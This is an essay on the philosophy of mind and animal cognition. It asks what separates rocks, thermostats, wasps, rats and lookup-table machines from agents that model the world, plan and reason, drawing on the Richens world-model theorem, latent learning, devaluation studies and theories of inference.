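One could add a condition that the system be able to detect its own errors, which the timer can't do. One could also follow Craik, who wanted the model to include the organism's own possible actions. The timer follows a single sequence of events. It holds no information about what would happen if the heater stayed on for a third step, so it can't be used to choose between actions. A model used for that would have to include the results of actions the system doesn't take.

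### What an agent needs to know to reach many goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require such a model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. The heater and the governor are good examples, but each does only one thing. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what an agent must have learned if it can reach many different goals.

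Their definition of a world model is close to Craik's. It gives the approximate probability of every possible next state, for each state of the environment and each available action. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal, such as "go to A and then to B", and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history. For every goal with up to *n* stages, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

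They prove that anyone who knows how such an agent would respond to different goals can work out the probabilities in its environment. If the true probability of some change is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For example, if *P* is one half and the agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of up to 101 stages and 0.024 for goals of up to 1,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover because the error can be larger than the probability itself. With 101 stages, the possible error for an event with a probability of 1 per cent is about 1.5 percentage points. An agent can therefore be competent without knowing much about unlikely events.

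The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a hatch 35 per cent of the time. We tell the agent that if it first turns left, it succeeds if the hatch opens at most *k* times in 20 presses, and if it first turns right, it succeeds if the hatch opens more than *k* times. An agent that always chooses the better chance will turn right when *k* is 6, because the hatch has a 58 per cent chance of opening more than six times. It will turn left when *k* is 7, because the hatch has a 60 per cent chance of opening at most seven times. We can infer from this switch in the agent's first move, without pressing the lever ourselves, that the hatch opens on roughly a third of presses. A bet over more presses would give a more exact estimate.

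Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to reach goals with more stages.

The theorem does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at its task even though an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. The theorem also doesn't apply to the heater, which can't take on a new goal, or to the doorstop. In this respect it is more informative than the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, which applies to everything that regulates.

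But the theorem is about what information an agent's choices contain, not how the agent makes them. Suppose an enormous table listed the right move for every goal and every history. Someone could work out how often the hatch opens by looking up the moves for the right series of bets. Yet an agent that followed the table would only look up its next move, without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that a model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent's choices alone can't show whether it contains a model that it runs, as Craik imagined, because that depends on how it makes them.

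*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds if the agent can't fully see the environment's state. It also holds if the agent sometimes acts at random, provided that its success rate is always more than half the best possible. An agent that needed only half could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

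The second extension of the theorem oddly implies that a good enough agent has the probabilities encoded in its choices even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals concern the real states, whether or not the agent can see them, so the agent may reach a goal without knowing it. The agent has to choose the better bet at the start and can then move at random until the bet is decided, since there is no time limit. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it would not need to know anything about this environment, because it would observe the same thing whatever it did.

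## From the rolling rock to the planning animal

In the blog post *Hot Air Doesn’t Disagree* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, describes a rabbit as "just eating grass, like a rock rolls downhill". He was making a narrow point about morality, although the sentence, read alone, seems to deny any difference between the rabbit and the rock.

Tim Tyler, a reader, had suggested that a fox and a rabbit disagree when they meet, because the rabbit favours continuing to graze and the fox favours eating the rabbit. Yudkowsky replied that things do not disagree just because they behave differently, or hot air would disagree with us by rising where we fall. Someone who disagrees with us about what to do has reasons, and hearing them might change our minds. Whatever makes a rabbit eat grass does not involve a thought such as "it is good for agents to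 do what they enjoy". Yudkowsky thought crediting the rabbit with such thoughts was as ridiculous as supposing that a rock decides to roll because it wants to be at the bottom of the hill and concludes that rolling will get it there.

In the same post, Yudkowsky grants that foxes and rabbits are more complex than rocks, only "not that complex in that particular way", since they don't process moral arguments. The claim he defends here is very plausible. But he also writes that we can infer no more from foxes chasing rabbits and rabbits running away than from rocks falling. The argument about morality doesn't support this much broader claim, because an animal that doesn't process moral arguments may still compare two patches of grass.

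In the comments, one reader pointed out that a rock's movement depends entirely on its circumstances, whereas a rabbit's nervous system lets it choose, within limits, which patch to eat and whether to come out when a fox may be nearby. Another said that rabbits, and even fruit flies, search among plans they could carry out, and that after training they may select a different plan in the same situation. A third suggested, as a minimal requirement, that a system be able to move from one place to another, compare the two, and stay or go back accordingly, which rabbits can do and rocks can't.

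Another reader thought everyone was assuming too much. Yudkowsky had written about inferring an "internal representation" of moral arguments. This reader called both words magical and said "soul" could replace the phrase with no loss. The complaint is fair when people use the phrase without saying what would count as an internal representation, though the conditions philosophers have set for internal models partly answer it. We can also ask, without using the phrase, which experiments a rabbit would pass and a rock would fail.

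### Getting round obstacles

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, doubted that there was a deep difference. In *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he describes a ball that seems to try to get round the obstacles on a slope. We know that it isn't trying, so the impression of intention is only in the watcher's mind. Minsky then describes Builder, an imagined agent that stacks blocks. If someone takes its blocks away, it takes them back, and if someone knocks its tower down, it builds another. Builder seems to want a tower, but once we know that it only finds blocks and puts them on top of others, it looks much more like the ball.

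Minsky thought that having a goal requires persistence and some image or description of the wanted state. A *difference-engine* has both, because it contains a description of an outcome and keeps acting until it achieves that outcome. But Minsky considered it futile to ask whether a difference-engine "really" wants anything. He said the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert showed that we can predict a ball's path perfectly by treating the ball as a difference-engine that aims to lower its own energy.

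This proves less than Minsky thought. Suppose a difference-engine builds towers of three blocks. Someone could change its stored description of the goal to four blocks and get taller towers. The ball has no stored description of low energy to change. We may be able to predict the ball's path by treating it as a difference-engine, but the "goal" we ascribe to it doesn't correspond to any part of the ball.

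Yudkowsky's later work separates the rock from the rabbit more carefully. *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, begins with a rock that shows no "wantlike" behaviour. It then describes an imaginary object that rolls down a mountain and repeatedly changes course to avoid getting stuck in high ravines. We would start to say this object behaved as if it wanted to be lower down.

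The ravines are a better test than Minsky's obstacles. A ball gets round a boulder because the boulder pushes it aside, but nothing pushes a ball away from a ravine before it falls in. To avoid the ravine, the ball would have to respond to ground it had not reached yet.

The essay's simplest real example of steering is a thermostat that turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. Two strips of metal that bend as they warm are enough to trip the switches, so the thermostat needn't contain a number for the temperature. Someone who kept statistics on such a house without knowing about the thermostat would find that cold weather hardly affected the indoor temperature but greatly increased gas use. When something that ought to vary stays steady and something else varies instead, that is a good sign that a system is correcting for disturbances.

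Coming back after a disturbance is not enough by itself. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl also comes back, but the push supplies the energy for its return. When a cold draught cools a house, the energy to warm it again comes from the heater's gas. The thermostat also has a sensor, which the marble and the rolling rock lack, and the sensor can fail while the heater still works. If it jams at 67°F, the heater will never switch off.

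### The wasp and the cricket

A thermostat with a jammed sensor runs the heating forever because nothing in it registers that the heating has made no difference. An animal that learned from results would eventually try something else. Past events can also change how a rock rolls, by chipping it for example, but the chip doesn't make the rock better at getting down.

For decades, cognitive scientists used a digger wasp as their standard example of an animal that does not learn in this way. The female *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She goes in alone, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the usual story, one wasp did this forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word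 "sphexish" for such mindless routines, and Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that counterevidence had been left out in the retelling. Hofstadter and Dennett took it from the engineer Dean Wooldridge, whose likely source was *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The same paragraph of that book also reports, though Wooldridge does not, that an American wasp studied by the entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham did drag its prey straight in after several trials.

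The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who devised the test and published it in 1879, had mixed results. The wasps in one colony never changed their routine. In another colony, a wasp went in alone two or three times, then seized the cricket by its antennae and took it straight down. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in a different place, Fabre found wasps that repeated the routine every time. He regarded the adaptable colony as the exception, which suited his belief that God had fixed each species' instincts.

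Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps went in alone after all fifteen moves. Ten broke the loop and took the prey straight in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

A wasp that breaks the loop looks as if she has learned. *The Road to Wanting* describes her as behaving as though she could reason from "my policy failed last time" to "it will probably fail again", but allows that a slightly less rigid set of reflexes could produce the same behaviour, for example one that skips any step after enough repetitions. The Peckhams' counts, which Keijzer quotes, fit this simpler explanation rather well. Their wasp took the prey straight in after the fifth move on the first day,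 the fourth on the next day and the eighth on the last day. If she had learned that the visit was useless, she should have dropped it sooner each time, although one wasp is too few to settle the matter.

The visit may also be useful. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, noticed that some of them turn round inside the burrow to pull the prey in. To pass the cricket test, they would have to turn somewhere else. Teschner also watched a wasp on a steep slope lose her caterpillar six times because it slid away while she was turning. The seventh time, she held it above the opening and braked it with her legs as she turned.

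Keijzer suggests that people kept telling the simpler story because it suited both those who wanted to set insects apart from the human mind and materialists who wanted to show that all minds are mechanisms. The story also affects our sense of what is an agent. In a 2003 experiment, moving shapes that usually look alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves. Similarly, the wasp may start to seem like a machine when we learn that an experimenter controls her. If so, part of the change is in the audience, since the wasp has the same nervous system before and after we hear about the forty trials.

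### What the wasp finds out

Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, studied how another digger wasp, *Ammophila pubescens*, inspects its nests on two heaths in Dorset. A mother lays an egg on a caterpillar in a burrow, seals the burrow, and comes back two or three days later to inspect it. She brings more caterpillars if the larva is healthy and abandons the nest if parasites have got in.

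The researchers offered 277 wasps a paralysed caterpillar at different points in this cycle. When the offer came just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused it, but when it came just after, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. The researchers conclude that a wasp's decision depends on information it gathers inside.

A fixed rule to refuse food before opening the nest and accept it afterwards, whatever the nest contains, could also produce these numbers. An older experiment makes that unlikely. Around 1940, Gerard Baerends and his wife gave wasps of the same genus artificial plaster nests and changed the number of caterpillars in them. Keijzer reports that the wasps adjusted how much food they brought, and that one inspection could affect what they did for the rest of that day and even the next. Baerends also got these wasps to repeat the retrieval of a caterpillar up to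 twenty times. These wasps can therefore be very flexible about how much food they bring but very rigid in how they get it into the nest.

The wasps can also keep track of up to nine nests in bare sand, among hundreds belonging to other females, according to a University of Exeter announcement of work by the biologist Jeremy Field and colleagues. Only 1.5 per cent of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest. The mothers fed their young in order of age and changed the order if one died. They also waited longer before feeding larvae that had started with a larger caterpillar, but the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, attributes this delay to a fresh inspection rather than memory of the first meal. Feeding the young in the right order without a fresh check is evidence that past events guide the wasp's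 behaviour, but it does not show that she foresees what will happen to a larva if she fails to come.

### Rats that knew the maze already

An animal can learn simply by repeating whatever worked before. Many psychologists in the early twentieth century thought all learning worked this way. In their view, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a movement, so a rat that has learned a maze has only learned to turn left at some points and right at others.

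Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought that rats also learn what leads where, even without a reward. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats run through a maze once a day. Some found food at the end every time, while others found none until day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the rats that first found food on day 11 did as well on day 12 as those that had found it every day.

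Before day 12, the regularly fed rats had made eleven rewarded runs and the other rats only one. If each reward strengthened the right turns by a similar amount, the other rats should have run on day 12 about as badly as the regularly fed rats had on day 2. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the other rats had learned the layout earlier but had no use for it until there was food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. The early runs may have had rewards of their own, such as getting out of the maze, and these might explain some gradual improvement, but a sudden improvement after the food appeared is harder to explain this way.

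In a later experiment, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened eighteen paths fanning out in different directions. Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that rats that had learned only which movements brought a reward should have taken path 9 or 10, which most resembled the old route, while rats with something like a map should have taken a path such as number 6, which pointed towards the food. Path 6 was the most popular, chosen by about a third of the rats, compared with the one in eighteen expected by chance.

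The usual objection is that the rats in the original experiment may have been heading for a lamp near the food, which they could do without knowing the layout. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, repeated the experiment with people and found no evidence that travelling a route automatically produces a map of it. They think cues close to the goal are important as beacons. But when they moved the light by 90 degrees before the test, people chose neither the path to the old goal nor the path to the light. Someone steering only by the light should have followed it.

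Tolman called what the rats had learned a *cognitive map*, and many philosophers and psychologists think the 1948 paper that made the term famous was an early attempt to explain behaviour by inner representations. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reads later psychology into the paper and badly distorts its meaning. Tolman's earlier definition of an expectation supports some caution about that reading. He said that a rat expects food at a certain place if, when hungry and finding its usual path blocked, it would take the path that pointed straight there. This is a counterfactual condition on behaviour and doesn't mention anything inside the rat, so Yudkowsky's reader could have accepted it without believing in anything magical.

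### Spoiling the food

In the 1980s, psychologists found a more exact way to tell whether an animal acts because of what it expects to get. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, they taught the rats to dislike one of the foods by pairing it with an injection that made them ill. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats that had learned to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than rats that had learned to dislike the other food.

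If pressing were only a habit, the two groups should have pressed equally. A *habit* here is a direct link from a situation to a movement, built by earlier rewards but containing no information about what those rewards were. The illness came later and somewhere else, so it could not have weakened the link. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing the lever brings this food, and that this food is now unpleasant.

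This is why the test has to take place without reward. If pressing still delivered the spoiled food, a rat with only a habit would press, taste the food, and soon learn to press less, so the result would look the same whether or not the rat had expected anything. Pressing also declines because it no longer brings food, but this affects both groups. The second food serves as a further control. Every rat has been ill, so illness in general can't explain why one group pressed less.

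Many laboratories now let rats choose between two actions. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, each action had earned a different food, grain pellets or sucrose pellets. Before the test, each rat could eat as much as it liked of one food for an hour, which makes that food less attractive for a while. It then had ten minutes with both actions available but no food. The researchers swapped the foods in a second test, so each rat served as its own comparison. Afterwards, they let the rats eat both foods to check that the hour of eating had put them off one.

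This check matters because an animal might keep pressing the lever out of habit or because it still likes the food. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes another safeguard. The lever delivered no food for five minutes, then delivered it again for 25 minutes. If a rat pressed as usual at first but slowed down once the food arrived, that would show that it no longer wanted the food but had not used that fact beforehand.

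A rat may press a lever for different reasons at different times. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with long training kept pressing for a food they had learned to dislike, while rats with less training did not. The cocaine study also reports that repeated exposure to the drug made rats act from habit. But *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, which used two levers and two foods, found that rats in all three treatment groups pressed less for the food they had just eaten (*p* < 0.001), with no reliable difference between the groups. Keeping track of which lever gives which food may prevent a habit from forming. If so, it is too general to say either that rats act from habit or that they act on expected outcomes.

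One objection to the devaluation test is that the rats may connect the food with the lever and not with pressing it. A lever that reminds them of disgusting food would then be less attractive to approach. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues later answered this by giving rats a single pole to push left for one food and right for another. The pole was the same both ways, yet the rats pushed it less in the direction that had produced the devalued food.

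Another difficulty is how the rat knows what a food is worth. In 1992, Bernard Balleine trained rats to press for a new food when they were not hungry, then made them hungry and tested them without reward. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. A rat can therefore act on an expected outcome and still get its value wrong, because it relies on what the food was like last time rather than on what its body needs now. This makes the process look less like foresight, but it is also good evidence that the rat has learned and stored the value.

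The devaluation test requires the rat to look only one step ahead. A rat could pass with two simple associations, from pressing to sugar and from sugar to disgust. Whether combining them amounts to inference depends on what reasoning requires.

### A line or a slope

*The Road to Wanting* presents the change from reflex to planning as gradual. It compares spiders, which may have fifty thousand neurons and build webs by rules close to "turn left here", with beavers, which can perhaps treat a leak in a dam as something to stop by whatever means work. A beaver that finds one kind of twig rotten might expect similar twigs to break and fetch different ones. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and that a biologist might say it underrates beavers, or even insects. It also argues that if planning became useful only at the human level, mice would never have evolved brains that use so much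 more energy than a spider's.

This is a good reason to think that small amounts of planning are useful, but it doesn't follow that rocks, thermostats, wasps and rats differ only in degree. A thermostat would even pass a version of the devaluation test. If someone turns the dial down, the heating goes off at once, without first warming the room to the old setting. But the thermostat can't learn what its switch does. If someone rewired it so that the heating switch started the air conditioning, it would go on cooling a cold room, whereas a rat can learn that a lever now does something different.

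Correcting for disturbances, learning from results and acting on an expected outcome are therefore separate abilities, and each can be limited to one kind of behaviour. Brockmann's wasps differed from one another in the same test, and Baerends's wasps could be rigid in one task and flexible in another. One of Yudkowsky's readers said that people can disagree about exactly when adulthood begins, but a six-day-old baby is certainly not an adult. There will be borderline cases here too, but the rock is not one of them, because it has none of these abilities.

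Using a heuristic requires less than planning does. The wasp's inspection seems to qualify, because she feeds the larva according to what she finds in the nest. A habit can qualify too. Yudkowsky's rabbit, for example, may go to a certain patch of clover every evening out of habit. To test this, we could make it ill after it eats clover somewhere else, then see whether it still sets out for the patch when it is too far away to smell it. If it does, the trip is probably a habit, which still depends on what the rabbit has learned and on its recognizing the way. If it goes elsewhere, it is probably acting on what it expects to find.

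### Singer's stone and mouse

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that rabbits have interests and rocks do not. The philosopher Peter Singer made a similar comparison in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that a stone kicked along the road by a schoolboy has no interests because it can't suffer, while a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer.

Singer's boundary depends on the capacity to suffer, not on how a thing selects its actions, so it need not fall in the same place as any of the others. A rat that presses a lever from habit can presumably still feel pain. A chess program compares the outcomes of millions of possible moves, but few people think it suffers. We also wouldn't learn whether a wasp can suffer by counting how many times she goes back into her burrow.

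## When an internal process counts as reasoning

Experimenters learned something about why a rat had been pressing a lever by spoiling its food and watching what it did next. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass any test of conversation without thinking.

### A reply for every conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a machine might count as thinking if a judge who exchanged typed messages with it couldn't tell it from a person. Block thinks judges are too gullible for this test to work. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

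Block therefore removes the judge from the definition before attacking it. In the improved version, a thing is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. "Intelligent" here means able to think at all, not cleverer than others. The definition covers possible conversations as well as actual ones, so a lucky run of good answers is not enough.

His machine meets this definition by looking up its replies. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers writes down every conversation in which one side always makes sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations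 that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The machine could reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
4. If a person and a machine could give the same replies in every possible conversation, and only the person is intelligent, the difference must lie in how they produce the replies.

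Block compares the machine's intelligence to a toaster's. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. He also describes Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones is bound either to win one game and lose the other or to draw both. This is a brilliant result, and he needs to know nothing about chess to achieve it.

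Block argues that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own and not the programmers', just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents helped to produce it. Gareth Evans's test supports the distinction between such a machine and one that only repeats stored answers. Suppose the programmers of a machine that imitates Aunt Bertha decide that her sister lives in York and not in Leeds. They have to find and change every stored conversation that depends on this, whereas the real Aunt Bertha would only have to learn one fact.

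The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred such sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. If the machine stored only one reply to each remark, only the other person's fifty sentences would vary, but that would still leave 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

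Block answers that the machine only has to be conceivable, because the definition was supposed to tell us what intelligence is. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This is a good argument against the definition, but the objection that the machine couldn't be built still matters when we treat conversation as evidence of intelligence. Anything that actually converses sensibly for an hour, including a language model, must produce its replies in a more compact way than the machine does. Good conversation can therefore be evidence of intelligence even if intelligence doesn't consist in it.

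A defender of the definition could add that the machine must not need a store of replies that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. As Block points out, this is already a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also describes a computer that meets this condition by calculating the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. He thinks this computer would not be intelligent either. That is less convincing, because its calculations would include a simulated brain whose states affect one another much as yours do, and the stored-reply machine has nothing like this.

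### A cause that is not a reason

Block says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, but admits he can't say much about what this is. Philosophers who study inference have tried to be more exact. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) begins with someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that they are wet. This inference takes hardly any effort, but the person still does it consciously.

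We can start by defining reasoning as forming or changing a belief or an intention on the basis of others. "On the basis of" is hard to explain, because one thought can cause another without being its basis. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, gives the example of a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but his fun isn't his reason for believing in the suffering. He would still believe in it if he found that he wasn't having fun.

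Sometimes a thought causes another thought that it would support, but in the wrong way. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. In Donald Davidson's example from 1973, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the man's weight and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason.

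The same can happen with beliefs. Suppose a hospital patient hears that everyone on her ward has flu. The news makes her so anxious that she feels hot and shaky, and she concludes from this that she has flu too. The news is good evidence for her conclusion and helped cause it, but she bases that conclusion on how she feels. If she learned that the news was false, she might still feel shaky and think she was ill.

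*The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* (Melis, 2026) adapts a case about Sam, a football fan who hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The teams were playing each other, so the conclusion follows, but Sam hates Real Madrid and would have drawn it from almost any news. Melis suggests that a genuine inference cannot be accidental in this way. The thinker would not have relied on the premises unless they reasonably supported the conclusion, and would give up the conclusion if a premise were lost and there were no other grounds for it. The word "reasonably" allows for mistakes, since people who reason badly are still reasoning.

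These conditions exclude Sam and the gloomy man. They don't fully define the right causal route, and no definition of it is generally accepted.

### What the tortoise wrote down

According to Boghossian's *taking condition*, a person who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of this. The person who wakes up after the rain meets this condition, but the gloomy man doesn't, because he doesn't think that his fun shows anything about suffering.

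The condition explains why we hold people responsible for their reasoning. Digestion can also go well or badly, but we don't blame people for digesting badly, because digestion isn't something they do. The condition also explains why nobody can jump straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if the theorem follows from the axioms, nobody can see that in a single step.

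It is also odd to conclude, "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) compares this to the oddness of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it", known as Moore's paradox. The paper argues that a theory of inference has to explain the oddness but need not accept the taking condition.

If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, a regress follows. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Lewis Carroll has the Tortoise ask Achilles to write down two premises from Euclid: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both, but not yet the conclusion that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks it to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The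 Tortoise agrees, tells him to write this down as another premise, and still doesn't accept the conclusion. Achilles now needs it to accept that if all three premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Months later he is still writing down premises, and the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one.

Suppose the person who wakes up after the rain believes that the two premises support the conclusion. If this belief serves as a third premise, the taking condition requires them to take all three beliefs to support the conclusion. That would be a fourth belief, which would require a fifth, and so on.

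Boghossian points out a similar problem with how the person came to believe that the premises support the conclusion. If they inferred it, that inference also needed a taking, and so did the one before it. On either version of the problem, nobody could finish an inference.

### Ways out of the regress

Boghossian answers that taking premises to support a conclusion means having a vivid impression that whenever premises like these are true, so is the conclusion. This impression is not an ordinary belief, and people don't reach it by inference. To explain how it can guide them, he compares it to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The intention controls the stroke without the player having to reason from it.

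The tennis example may imply that inference doesn't require taking. If a conditional intention can guide a stroke directly, perhaps the belief that rain wets the streets can lead directly to the belief that they are wet. Boghossian would answer that nothing would then distinguish this step from the gloomy man's association. But the two would still differ, because someone who learned that it hadn't rained would stop believing that the streets were wet, unless they had another reason to believe it. Melis's separate objection to Boghossian is that an impression can't justify an inference unless something justifies the impression.

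Broome (2012) sets the taking condition aside because it doesn't suit reasoning about what to do. Someone who intends to go to Paris and believes this requires a ticket forms the intention to buy one. This is clearly reasoning, but not because the person takes "I will go to Paris" to be evidence for "I will buy a ticket".

In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome proposes that people reason by following a rule that takes them from the contents of some attitudes to the content of a new one. On his account, following a rule means being disposed to proceed in a certain way and having this seem right. "Seeming right" includes being open to correction. Someone adding up a restaurant bill finds each step right, but would stop finding it right if a second attempt gave a different total. Because the rule isn't one of the premises, the account avoids Lewis Carroll's regress, in which the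 Tortoise demands that each rule of inference be added as another premise. Broome also counts following a bad rule as reasoning. Kripke's doubt about whether a disposition can determine which rule someone is following still applies to his account.

Wright (2012) recommends giving up the taking condition altogether. He compares inferring with acting for a reason, which doesn't seem to need a separate judgment that the reason is a good one. He also points out that people infer from premises they don't believe. Someone may work out what would follow from a rival's theory, hoping to find something absurd, without coming to believe any of it.

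In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum keep an undemanding form of taking. They think a mind can have built-in rules that lead from some representations to others. When such a rule guides a step, the thinker already implicitly takes the premises to support the conclusion, without having to believe that they do. The rule would apply to any thoughts of the right form, whereas the gloomy man's habit connects only fun and suffering. Someone who could go from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained" to "the streets are wet" could make the same kind of step about trains and timetables.

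Another possibility is that taking is a feeling. Shea says that a thinker has some sense that the conclusion follows, rather than just popping up, but that this sense should not require an explicit belief about one's own beliefs. Melis draws on Shea's work to suggest that a step can simply feel right or doubtful, and that this feeling makes us go ahead or hesitate. Experiments provide evidence for such feelings in animals. In one kind, the subject gets a reward for correctly sorting patterns into dense and sparse, and a time-out for a mistake, but can also skip a pattern. Humans and some other animals skip mainly the borderline ones.

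Feelings alone can't make a process count as reasoning, since a prejudice can feel right too. Melis therefore combines them with the dispositions that Sam lacked. This seems to me the best proposal that keeps the taking condition, because the dispositions exclude associations and the feeling gives the thinker a point of view without adding a premise.

### Inference without self-awareness

Susanna Siegel thinks that people can infer without knowing what they are responding to. In an example from "Inference without Reckoning" (2019), you are in line at a post office, listening to the clerk talk to the customer in front of you, and it strikes you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to the clerk's tone of voice, expression and way of handling the parcels, but you couldn't say so or state any rule that connects these things with kindness. Siegel still counts this as an inference, which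 can be reasonable or unreasonable like any other.

The example is strong because many everyday judgments of people are like this, and we criticize each other for them. Boghossian could say that you tacitly take the clerk's manner to show kindness. He explains quick inferences like the one about the rain in the same way, and compares them to unlocking a phone. People first follow the instructions consciously and later do it while thinking about something else, but they can usually recover the rule if something goes wrong. In the post office you can't recover any rule, so it is less clear what the tacit taking would amount to.

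Cameron Buckner asks in "Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds" (2019) how little an animal without language would need to act rationally. He suggests that many practical inferences are judgments of similarity. Suppose a monkey finds an unfamiliar fruit and eats it because its colour and smell resemble those of ripe fruit. On Buckner's view, this comparison can explain the action as rational if it is sensitive to the features that count as the monkey's reasons. The judgment is also good if those features go with ripeness where the monkey lives. The monkey can have some control over the process if it can sense that a match is poor and look again.

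Whether vision involves inference is more controversial. In the 1860s Hermann von Helmholtz described seeing as unconscious inference. For example, a grey disc that is lighter at the top usually looks like a bump, and one that is lighter at the bottom looks like a hollow, as if the visual system assumed that light comes from above. The assumption can change with experience. In 2004 Wendy Adams and colleagues reported that people who could feel the shapes as well as see them came to interpret the shading differently.

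Boghossian doesn't count this as inference, because we don't hold people responsible for what their visual systems do. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* defends a much broader use of the word, under which the visual system does infer the bump. This use covers any step from inputs and existing representations to new ones that we can evaluate as rational, taking into account factors such as speed and economy.

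This dispute is partly about how to use a word and partly about a factual question, which is what the process responds to. If you know that a lamp is shining on the disc from below, the disc may still look like a bump. Your visual system is then not using a belief that you could use in reasoning. Siegel emphasizes cases where beliefs do seem to affect what people see. In one example, Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and when she sees his neutral face, it looks angry. Siegel thinks that if Jill's fear shaped how his face looked, her experience is weaker evidence of his anger than it would otherwise be.

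### The machine and the gloomy man again

The stored-reply machine passes the test of sensible behaviour, but it doesn't take one claim to support another, and no step seems right to it. The less demanding views have more trouble ruling it out, because it does follow a built-in rule, which is to find the matching record and print the next line. Its replies also depend on what came before. It might say the streets are wet if you tell it that it rained, and something else if you tell it that it didn't.

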